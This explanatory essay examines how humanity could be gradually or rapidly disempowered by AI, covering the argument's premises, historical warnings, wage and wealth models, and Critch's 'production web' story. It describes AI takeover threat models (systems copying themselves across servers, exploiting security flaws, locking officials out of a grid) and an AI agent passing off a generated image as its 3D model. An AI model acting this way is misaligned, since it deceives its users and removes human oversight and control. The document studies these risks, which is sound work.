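# How humanity could be sidelined or destroyed once machines decide on production, consumption and force

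## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Companies already leave many small decisions about trading, deliveries and advertising to software. Some researchers expect that machines will in time also decide what an economy produces, who consumes the output, and when soldiers or police use force. These decisions set the course of whole societies, so the researchers fear that people would lose control of their own future. Humanity might die out, or survive, even in comfort, without any influence over what happens to it.

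*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a compact version of the argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). In this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. The systems also gain decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill at making decisions lets them manipulate the situation. People therefore lose control of the future, which then turns out badly by human standards. AI Impacts also lists the reply that people already own software that far surpasses them at particular tasks, and owning it does not seem to have disempowered them.

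The reply has force. Anyone who wants to answer it must explain why delegation to AI would differ from delegation to a chess program or a route planner. A fuller version of the argument tries to do so with a claim about institutions, meaning the governments, firms and armies through which people act together. It has five premises:

1. Machines become able to do nearly all work, planning and fighting.
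2. Competition rewards the firms, states and armies that delegate to machines.
3. Institutions have served people largely because they needed people, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
4. Once that need has gone, and effective control with it, the loss is hard to reverse.
5. People without influence survive only if their survival suits the machines or the machines' few owners.

Premise 3 answers the reply. A chess program doesn't make its owner less necessary to employers and governments, but a machine that can do nearly everything does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the premise most fully. The premise is a claim about history, so historical evidence can count for or against it. Evidence on premises 1 and 2 is accumulating as companies build and sell AI systems. Nobody has yet observed the situation that premises 4 and 5 describe, so the case for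 them rests on inference.

Premise 1 is not true in December 2026, though parts of it are coming closer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. Without human help, the agents finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on the training of new models but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users. The research group Epoch AI tested whether six models could replace its staff by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. In October the answer was "not yet", according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Over six months, however, the best models went from struggling with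 the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. All of these results come from research, office work and games, so they are weak evidence for the part of premise 1 that concerns running an economy or commanding an army.

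### What it means to lose control

A hypothetical energy minister signs a national plan once a year. The plan sets which power stations the country builds, which users lose supply in a shortage and how much fuel the army holds in reserve. Officials used to draft it, and the minister could ask them for their reasons. Now an AI system drafts the plan, other AI systems check it, and nobody in the ministry can tell a good plan from a bad one. The law still gives the minister the final decision, but rejecting the plan means choosing another, and only the AI systems could find that plan's faults.

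The minister is signing a strategic decision, a choice that sets the large aims of an economy, a state or a war and that later choices must fit. A dispatcher who lets software route a repair crew gives up very little, but a country that lets software choose its power stations will live with the choice for decades, and many smaller decisions, such as where to put factories, will follow from it.

The minister still has the formal right to approve the plan but has lost effective control, the practical ability to understand, refuse and reverse a decision. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that the slowness of human action could nullify people's "effective control" of their machines. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but they may not do so until long after it has finished its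 task, when criticism no longer does any good. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot stand because he receives no information about the position of his body. The minister likewise still has the power to refuse but lacks the information to know when to use it. AI Impacts compares the situation to that of a child monarch such as Henry VI, who holds official power but is far less competent than his advisers, though this comparison is if anything too hopeful, because a child can become more competent as he grows up.

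People who delegate decisions can keep meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component, so long as they can challenge decisions, revise the aims and change the arrangements (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). Suppose the minister could try the plan in one province first, order a rival plan from an unrelated supplier, and return to last year's system if the new one disappointed. The minister would then have effective control without following any of the calculations. The number of decisions machines make is therefore poor evidence of lost control. It is more useful to know whether people have workable alternatives and whether they ever use them.

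Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It has two degrees, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay as well off as before or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. If human incomes double while the economy grows twentyfold, people can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy falls to a tenth of what it was. The energy plan might give households a little more electricity each year but send nearly all the new supply to computing centres. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms. The plan would leave homes unheated, and no one could overrule it. From here on, "marginalisation" means lasting disempowerment of a humanity that survives. Because the disempowerment must be lasting, advocates of the argument have much more to prove.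 For Sienicki and Sienicki, permanent disempowerment requires that people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, and evidence of heavy dependence on machines does not establish either.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what people want. A system can follow its instructions exactly and still be poorly aligned. Wiener imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country. The definition includes institutions because a ministry's planning system might do exactly what the ministry specifies even though the ministry has stopped serving the public.

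People could lose control to machines gradually or rapidly. In the gradual case, they hand over many separate decisions without anyone seizing power. A minister might approve the use of an AI planning system every year, each time for good reasons, until after twenty years no one remembers how to do without it. In the rapid case, AI systems take control against human wishes within days to a few years. The planning system might, for instance, use its access to the grid to shut the ministry out. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, describes sudden takeover as the conventional account of existential catastrophe from AI and gradual disempowerment as a newer one.

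The gradual route depends on all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give all five together about a 33% chance, so a person can find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion. The rapid route doesn't depend on premise 3, because machines able to seize power could do so however institutions had treated people until then. It also requires AI systems that act against human wishes and are capable enough to win, which the list of premises doesn't include.

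### From Butler to *Science*

The novelist Samuel Butler put most of these ideas into *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". He predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy" over the world. People would then stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people, and would probably be better off than in their wild state. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they depend on people to feed them, repair them and build their successors. This is an early form of premise 3, and Butler saw that it was weak, because the dependence lasts only until machines can reproduce without help, and people have an interest in bringing that about. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. That last remark anticipates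 premise 4, though the letter is playful in tone and its evidence is little more than an analogy with evolution.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could improve their reasoning by talking to each other. He thought they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

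I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war building machines to beat a rival state, supplied a mechanism in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often drop this condition, but Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good's paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines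 from taking over. No one read the note aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat found it years later among papers that Good's assistant gave him. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, takes Good to have feared machines that were no longer tools, without supposing that they would be hostile. Good left no worked-out case for his change of mind, but his remark about international competition states premise 2.

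The best-known modern warning is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors, first posted in 2023 and published in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. The paper warns that unchecked progress could culminate in a large-scale loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". AI systems with undesirable goals might win people's trust, acquire money, copy themselves across the world's servers and exploit security flaws. But they would not need to plot for influence "if it is freely handed over". People might hand it over because companies, governments and armies that keep paying for human checks on AI decisions risk losing to rivals that do not.

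Stuart Russell, a co-author, called the paper "a consensus paper by leading experts" in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. But according to its abstract, researchers do not agree on how exactly such risks arise, and the crucial sentence uses "could" without giving a probability. The paper is good evidence that prominent scientists take the outcome seriously, but much weaker evidence for any particular path to it.

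### Obedience, command and relevance

Discussions of losing control often run together three questions: whether machines obey, whom they obey, and whether people still matter to the result. A sum that Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposed for estimating the danger from "rogue" AI helps to pull them apart. Let *a* be the chance that within ten years people know how to build an AI system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a price a midsize company can afford. Given such a system, let *b* be the chance that someone deliberately orders it to do something catastrophic, and *c* the chance that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. Let *d* be the chance that existing defences hold. The risk is then roughly

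*a* × (1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)) × (1 − *d*).

The middle factor is the chance that at least one of the two bad events happens, assuming they are independent. With invented values of one half for *a* and *d* and one fifth for *b* and *c*, the risk is 9%. If engineers solved the problem of obedience completely, *c* would be zero, but the risk would fall only to 5%, because a perfectly obedient machine would also obey a person who orders harm.

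Suppose also that nobody ever gives such an order. Both *b* and *c* are then zero, and so is the risk. The planning system obeys the lawful government, but the minister still cannot tell what the plan will do to the country. Bengio designed the sum for rogue AI, so this is not an error on his part, but reassuring answers to the questions about obedience and command would leave the question about relevance open. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how that might look. In its scenario, the AI systems deceive no one and follow the directions they receive. When company boards try to overrule them, the share price plummets, and officials do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them successfully.

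80,000 Hours also gives reasons for doubt, one of which bears directly on premise 4. If AI systems are obedient, people could use them to notice the drift and correct it. The minister could ask who loses under the plan, and ask for a version in which they do not. It seems to me that a technical obstacle remains unless the minister can recognise an honest answer.

[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. The closing paragraph should read as follows.]

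80,000 Hours also gives reasons for doubt, and one bears directly on premise 4. If AI systems are obedient, people could use them to notice the drift and correct it. The minister could ask who loses under the plan, and request a version in which those people do not lose. This works only if the minister can recognise an honest answer. In a 2023 passage quoted by AI Impacts, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compares people in this position to an eight-year-old who has inherited a vast company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants have the child's interests at heart and others merely interview well, and the child has very little to help tell them apart.

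## Production: what people lose when machines do the work

A minister who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one still has a safeguard, because people have to carry the plan out. If the plan or the pay is bad enough, the engineers who run the power stations can demand better terms, leave for another employer or strike. They need no special insight into the calculations behind the plan to do this. Machines that could run the power stations alone would remove this safeguard.

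How much workers can demand depends on what their employer would lose without them. An engineer with a second job offer can hold out for a wage close to what the work is worth to the company. Engineers who strike together can halt all of the company's output, which is usually a far greater loss than the sum of what each could threaten alone. People who object to an industry can also refuse to work in it, which forces it to pay more or change its practices. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all of this influence. An industry that people shun could use AI workers, and a union would lose leverage once the employer could replace its members. They give even more weight to the influence workers have, without planning it, through their spending. Labour has received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and workers spend that money on what they want, which gives firms a reason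 to produce it.

### Why firms would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues first argue that competition pushes firms to hand over authority as well as labour. Two wholesalers might use the same software to decide what stock to buy. One has a manager review every order, which takes a day, and the other lets the software order at once. If the software usually chooses better than the manager, the review adds cost and delay for no benefit, and the first wholesaler loses business. The same applies to choosing investments and suppliers.

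Competition pushes firms to drop human checks only where the software is better and its mistakes cost little. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a set of test results from July 2026, includes a commission to redesign a bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and a good-looking picture that was supposed to show the model but had been made with an image generator. A firm that sent this to a client unchecked might well have lost the client. In this kind of work, competition still rewards human checks, though it will stop doing so if errors become rare enough.

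AI workers are also easy to copy. Training a hundred more human engineers takes years, but a company with one competent AI engineer can start a hundred copies at once, each able to work around the clock, if it has enough chips to run them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024), examines a case in which software suddenly becomes able to do a group of tasks while suitable chips are scarce. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) At first people keep doing those tasks, and their wages fall as companies install more chips. Once machines have displaced everyone from those tasks, wages recover, because the extra output makes the remaining human work more valuable.

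The law requires employers to pay minimum wages, follow safety rules and make social security contributions, but it places few comparable duties on owners of AI systems. Suppose these duties add $20 to every $100 of wages. A firm then saves money by installing a machine that does the same work for $110. Automation can therefore spread before machines are the more efficient choice. This is probably the pressure on firms that a government could most easily remove.

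People may also stop acquiring skills before any machine has replaced them, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects software to be doing accountants' work ten years from now has little reason to spend four years learning accountancy, and an employer who expects the same has little reason to train juniors. Accountants then become scarce and firms turn to the software sooner, which makes the expectation partly self-fulfilling.

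A fall in enrolment on one kind of course would be weak evidence that this has begun, because students who switch from programming to nursing still learn a skill that employers need and keep some bargaining power. Only a general decline in human skill would matter here.

### Why wages can rise and then collapse

Past machines mostly made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved on to other work. It is therefore fair to ask why wages should suffer this time. A small model, simplified from Korinek and Suh's, offers an answer consistent with this history.

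Suppose an economy's output depends on a great many tasks, all equally important and all necessary. Machines can do a share *b* of them, only people can do the rest, and there are *k* machines for every worker. On any task open to both, one machine does as much as one worker. Firms spread the machines evenly over the automated tasks, in proportion *k*/*b*, and the workers evenly over the others, in proportion 1/(1 − *b*). Under a standard assumption that economists call Cobb-Douglas, every task earns an equal share of income, and output per worker is

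(k/b)ᵇ × (1/(1 − b))¹⁻ᵇ.

Labour's share of income is 1 − *b*, because people do that share of the tasks. Multiplying output per worker by labour's share gives the wage:

((1 − b)k/b)ᵇ.

With 100 machines per worker, and the wage set at 1 when people do everything, the model gives these values:

| Share of tasks automated | Wage | Labour's share of income | Output per worker | Earnings of one machine |
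|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 80% | 4.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50% | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 20% | 66 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 10% | 87 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1% | 101 | 1 |

The wage peaks at about 14, when machines do roughly 72% of the tasks. Automating a task raises output by giving plentiful machines more to do, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But it also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker easier to do without. When machines do half the tasks, one more percentage point of automation raises the wage by about 2.6%. When they do nine tenths, one more point lowers it by about 7.6%, because the displaced workers have only a tenth of the tasks to move into.

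By the last row, a worker earns what a firm would pay for a machine to do the same job. Just past this point, firms have more workers than they can use on the tasks that only people can do, so some people work alongside machines on tasks that either can do. Firms won't pay these workers more than they pay for the machines. They don't have to pay more for the human-only tasks either, because workers will move over from the shared tasks for the same wage. The result is relative disempowerment. Workers are exactly as well off as when they started, but they receive 1% of an economy that has grown a hundredfold, and the owners of the machines receive the rest.

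In this model, workers' power to halt production by striking outlasts high wages and then disappears almost at once. With 99% of tasks automated, pay has already collapsed, but a walkout by every worker would still stop production because the remaining tasks need people. If machines could do those tasks too, the same walkout would only reduce output from 101 to 100. In practice, workers' power would probably weaken sooner, since firms can stockpile goods before a strike and badly paid outsiders have a strong reason to take strikers' places.

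The table holds the number of machines fixed, but in a real economy it would change. With 1,000 machines per worker instead of 100, the wage at 90% automation is 69 rather than 8.7. Korinek and Suh therefore treat the outcome as a race between automation and the building of new machines. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) says that wages may fall if automation goes too fast, even if it never becomes complete. After full automation, however, more machines cannot raise wages, because no task is left that only people can do.

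Korinek and Suh simulate several automation scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and some tasks always remain, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow with it. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that point, while output growth reaches 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, a burst of automation sharply lowers wages, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages start to recover around the ninth year as the stock of machines catches up.

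Other assumptions matter as much as the speed of automation. Workers do worse if the supply of minerals or land is fixed, and in one version wages peak after about ten years even though automation is slow. Workers do better if research is automated, because new technology can raise the output of both workers and machines, so that wages grow again after a collapse. Although none of these curves is a forecast, they show that wages can rise for a long time and then collapse, so rising wages can't settle whether automation will eventually lower them.

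Labour's share of income is not a reliable warning either. It falls from the start in the table, but it can stay high until late if tasks are harder to substitute for one another than Cobb-Douglas allows, as Korinek and Suh usually assume. Their simulations begin with machines doing 61% of tasks and labour still receiving 66% of income. Wages can also fall more steeply than under Cobb-Douglas. In one example with ten machines per worker, wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks, then lose about 85% of their value by the time machines do 91%.

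### How much work machines can do now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole jobs that clients pay for. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on online platforms, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if they judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

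In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both another Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the rise, because for the July tests the evaluators also gave agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. The improvement is still real, since employers can buy such tools too.

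Cost matters as well as quality. The July tests allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full allowance, each success would have cost about $950, well above the average human price, and someone would still have had to check which attempts had succeeded. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same allowance would mean a cost of about $360 per success.

The step from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is strong evidence that premise 1 is becoming truer for work on a computer. It does not mean that *b* is now 0.41. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to a client, and work such as search-engine marketing whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the projects are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply the automation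 of whole professions. Their point has held up so far: for all its success with freelance projects, Fable 5.2 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

AI seems to be gaining the ability to do single tasks across many kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) drew on over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled more than 6,000 text-based tasks from US occupations. It found little sign of abrupt jumps confined to a few tasks, and concluded that AI mostly improves continuously and across a broad range of tasks. This offers some reassurance to workers who fear overnight redundancy, but in the wage model even a perfectly smooth rise in *b* produces a sudden fall in pay near the end. Like the freelance projects, these evaluations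 measure what AI can do, not how many jobs have been lost, and an employer may have many reasons not to use a capable machine.

Automation of management is further behind. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that firms had delegated a small share of decisions to software, in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendation, and that individual people still guided most economic activity. The Remote Labor Index leaves the main managerial decisions to people by design. A client has already decided what to commission, and a human evaluator decides whether to accept the finished work.

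The July tests include one experiment in handing over a manager's job. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched them on older models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%, so at least three in five of the projects it approved were not good enough. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a firm could already use such a judge to choose between AI suppliers. But a firm that let it sign off finished projects would have shipped many that were not good enough.

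### Whether people would still have work worth paying for

The newsletter Import AI (2026) set the July results against the old economic idea of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so long as each concentrates on the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose a machine can produce ten reports or forty designs in a day, and a worker can produce one report or one design. The machine gives up four designs for every report it writes, while the worker gives up only one. Having the worker write reports leaves the machine more time for designs, so together they produce more. By this argument, people will always have something useful to do.

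People will probably still find work, since comparative advantage guarantees that a trade exists, but whether they can live on the pay depends on the price of computing. Suppose a machine writes ten reports a day and a worker writes one. If the machine costs $20 a day to run, each of its reports costs $2, and no employer will pay the worker more than that for a day's work. If the machine costs $5,000 a day, the worker could earn up to $500.

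*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves a general version of this limit. Once AGI exists and computing power is abundant, nobody earns more than the value of the computing power that would replace them. Because computing power keeps growing while the number of people does not, labour's share of income tends to zero. The paper also finds, however, that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them, taken together, at least that much. In the table above, too, the wage ends where it began. This result counts against the claim that automation by itself leads to absolute disempowerment.

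The guarantee is weakest on land and energy, because a zone without AI must outbid the machines' owners for both. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would be outbid even for necessities. Restrepo acknowledges the problem and replies that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Neither side can show which effect would be larger. The guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so particular trades could still be ruined.

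Abundance is also some way off. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs the equivalent of between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. The world's several billion brains therefore have at least a thousand times the computing power of its computers. These estimates are extremely rough, and a machine may need much less computing power than a brain to do a given job. But they suggest that a shortage of chips could protect wages for a while after the software is ready.

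Another objection concerns bottlenecks, the tasks that limit total output. If machines do 95% of a job and people must do the rest, output depends on those people, and their pay should soar. This is true up to a point in the wage model, and it is why the wage reaches 13 with 80% of tasks automated. But high pay also gives people a reason to automate the bottleneck. Restrepo shows that if this is technically possible and computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates every task that growth depends on, leaving people at most the work that growth doesn't need.

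The objection succeeds if some essential tasks stay beyond machines permanently. Korinek and Suh find that wages can then rise indefinitely, provided that enough such tasks remain and automation does not proceed faster than machines are built. Anyone who expects such tasks to remain is denying premise 1, and current tests cannot prove them wrong. Even so, the gains might not reach most people. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group who can still do the hardest tasks earn more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

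Customers may still prefer people. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" for occupations that society chooses to keep human, such as priests and judges, and calculate that enough of them would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. That seems right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less convincing about a priest or a live performer, since the congregation or audience may want the person. Restrepo also expects hospitality and live performance to remain partly human.

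Reserving jobs for people by law is expensive. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation from the fourteenth year of their 20-year scenario to maximize wage growth. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first but eventually forgoes almost all it could have produced. A state that feared faster-growing rivals would find this policy hard to sustain.

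Human service might also pay well without giving people much power. Musicians, for example, cannot shut down a country by striking, as power-station engineers can. Restrepo observes that today's economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working, whereas in the economy he models "we would not be missed". Musicians' pay would also depend on audiences with money to spend. Once wages provided little of that money, it would have to come from owning machines or from the state.

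## Consumption: whose wants the economy serves

When households buy less beef and more chicken, farmers change what they raise without being told to. Shops reorder what sells, wholesalers pass the orders on, and farmers who keep raising cattle have to accept lower prices. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, so what people will pay for largely determines what US firms make.

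Buyers' influence on production depends on how much they can spend, regardless of how badly they need the goods. A family with $100 to spend on electricity has a tenth of the influence of a data centre with $1,000. If wages shrink to a very small share of all income, as they do at the end of the wage model, firms will gain more from serving whoever receives the rest.

### How an economy could grow with few human customers

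Firms could dismiss their workers and still have customers, because firms also sell to other firms. A mine buys robots, the robot maker buys metal and electricity, and the power company buys robots to build more power stations. The output of all three can grow for as long as they keep reinvesting.

Suppose households buy 70 units of output a year and firms buy 30 units of new machinery. Household purchases stay at 70, while firms' purchases grow by 25% a year. (Growth rates here are continuous, so a quantity growing at rate *g* for *t* years is multiplied by e^(*gt*).) After ten years, firms buy about 365 units, and households' share of output has fallen from 70% to 16%, though no household buys less than before.

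Today, firms buy machines because they expect consumers to eventually buy something the machines help produce, or because their owners want profits to spend. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story of how a much stranger economy, which builds machinery only to build more machinery, might arise without anybody choosing it.

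In the story, technology companies start selling "management assistant" software, which studies a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. Firms that hold back from automating fall behind. The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, can agree deals faster than people can, so they trade more and more with each other. Manufacturers join them, bringing robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms, which Critch calls the "production web", can operate without supplies from anyone else. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have retired their human staff with generous packages and replaced them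 with machines.

At first people benefit, because the web sells them a wealth of goods at low prices. But to avoid delays at human-run banks, the firms switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can make a case in court, since competition law depends on showing harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web's facilities for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms no longer need to appease anyone, and their operations gradually deplete or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

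Critch also tells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch argues that competitive pressure to produce drives the process no matter who takes each step, so correcting or closing one company would not stop it.

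The weak part of the story is its account of the firms' goals. If a firm's software served its shareholders faithfully, it would pay them the profits, and if they ran short of drinking water, it would use its factories to supply them. Critch instead has the firms roughly maximise production, because their software learned its aims from whatever worked in the early boom. The story effectively assumes that the firms are misaligned, and competition alone wouldn't produce its ending. Competition could make misalignment worse, though, if boards followed their rivals in dropping the reviews that keep software in line with what shareholders want. We don't know how far the software would then drift, and the story has no numbers from which to estimate it.

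### Richer people with a smaller share

Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth, and AI systems, or firms that no person effectively controls, hold the other 10%. People's wealth grows at 5% a year and the rest at 25%. If total wealth starts at 100, it develops like this:

| Year | People's wealth | Other wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 148 | 122 | 55% |
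| 20 | 245 | 1,484 | 14% |
| 30 | 403 | 18,080 | 2% |

People lose majority ownership in year 11, when they are already 70% better off than at the start and have little obvious reason to complain. After 30 years they are about 4.5 times richer than at the start but own about 2% of everything.

People's share after *t* years is 9/(9 + e^(0.2*t*)), where 0.2 is the gap between the two growth rates. The growth rates affect the share only through this gap. If the gap were two percentage points instead of twenty, people would keep their majority for 110 years.

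Both growth rates are invented, and the twenty-point gap between them is enormous, but such a gap could arise without any theft or bad investment. Suppose everyone earns 25% on their wealth, people spend a fifth of their wealth each year on living, and the machine-run firms reinvest everything. People's wealth then grows at 5% a year while the firms' wealth grows at 25%. Owners who spent only 1% of their wealth each year would close most of the gap and keep their majority for about 220 years. A billionaire could easily live on 1% of their wealth, but a family with modest savings could not.

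So far this disempowerment is relative. It could become absolute, because "4.5 times richer" assumes constant prices, and the price of land would rise. Machines can make more furniture but hardly any more land. If people and machine-run firms put the same fraction of their wealth into land, people's share of land will match their share of wealth, falling from 90% to 2% by year 30. If people need a tenth of the land to feed themselves, they drop below that after about 22 years, even though their measured wealth keeps rising. To keep a tenth of the land in year 30, they would have to put about five times as large a fraction of their wealth into it as the firms do.

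The same could happen with energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues add that suppliers might stop making resource-intensive goods for people because machine customers would be more profitable, while goods that take mostly thought to produce, such as entertainment, stay cheap. People could then be short of heating while still having plenty of films to watch.

Machines can price people out only of resources that both need. Computers don't need topsoil, and a data centre can stand in a desert. Energy is a more serious worry, because people and machines both need a lot of it. The effect also depends on who owns the land at the start. Rising prices make a farmer who owns his fields richer, and he keeps them unless he chooses to sell. Tenants and people who buy food lack this protection and can be priced out.

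Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a "dual" economy in which people and autonomous AI systems accumulate capital side by side. The human share of this economy gradually vanishes, although inequality among people may fall again as their part stagnates. The arrangement lasts only while AI systems respect human property. The economists warn that competition for energy, land and minerals could lead to conflict, after which capable systems might take what they wanted. It is unclear whether people would survive the resulting scarcity.

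### If people own the machines

In the example, 10% of wealth belonged to something other than people, but today machines own nothing. People hold the shares in AI companies, so it seems that people will collect the profits and live on them, however little they work.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge replies to this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) with the history of actual landlords. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics in most societies. They were well placed to own the factories and railways, but within one or two centuries they became minor players at best, in many countries without any violence.

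Part of the explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed, and knowledge of farmland did not help aristocrats judge which steel mills to invest in. They might have bought a share of everything, but most of the growth came from new firms, which often needed little outside money and were hard for outsiders to buy into. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel see a similar trend today, with returns increasingly going to investors in private companies, especially AI start-ups, that ordinary savers cannot buy into.

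Landlords also could not charge industrialists as much as they charged farmers. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set a rent that took nearly all the surplus, but he did not know what a factory would earn. Millidge expects human investors to be equally ignorant about businesses run by AI agents. The agents would keep some of the gains and reinvest them, and the original owners' share would shrink with every round of growth. Owners who lose 1% of their share in each round still have about half of it after 69 rounds, but if they lose half each time, which is closer to Millidge's guess about past revolutions, they have less than 1% of it after seven.

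The analogy is imperfect because the aristocrats lost out to other people, not to machines. Unless AI systems can keep property, any gains that today's owners lose will go to other human owners, and humanity as a whole will lose nothing. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI systems might get property by being granted legal personhood, acting through human "puppets", or operating illegally. Millidge wants to stop AI systems from becoming able to copy themselves, trade and support themselves, and concedes that businesses have little direct reason to build such systems when obedient ones would be more useful. This makes the loss of wealth to AI systems look more preventable than the history suggests.

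Millidge's argument about managers is harder to answer because it works even if people own everything. Shareholders already have little say over how managers run a company, since the managers know far more about it and have much more reason to care about the details. If the managers were AIs that thought faster than people and coordinated with one another, shareholders would be in the position of the minister with the energy plan. The 2% in the table would then be an overestimate of people's influence. Even so, Millidge expects that most people will live better than they do now, that the change will take decades or centuries, and that human political power will outlast human economic power.

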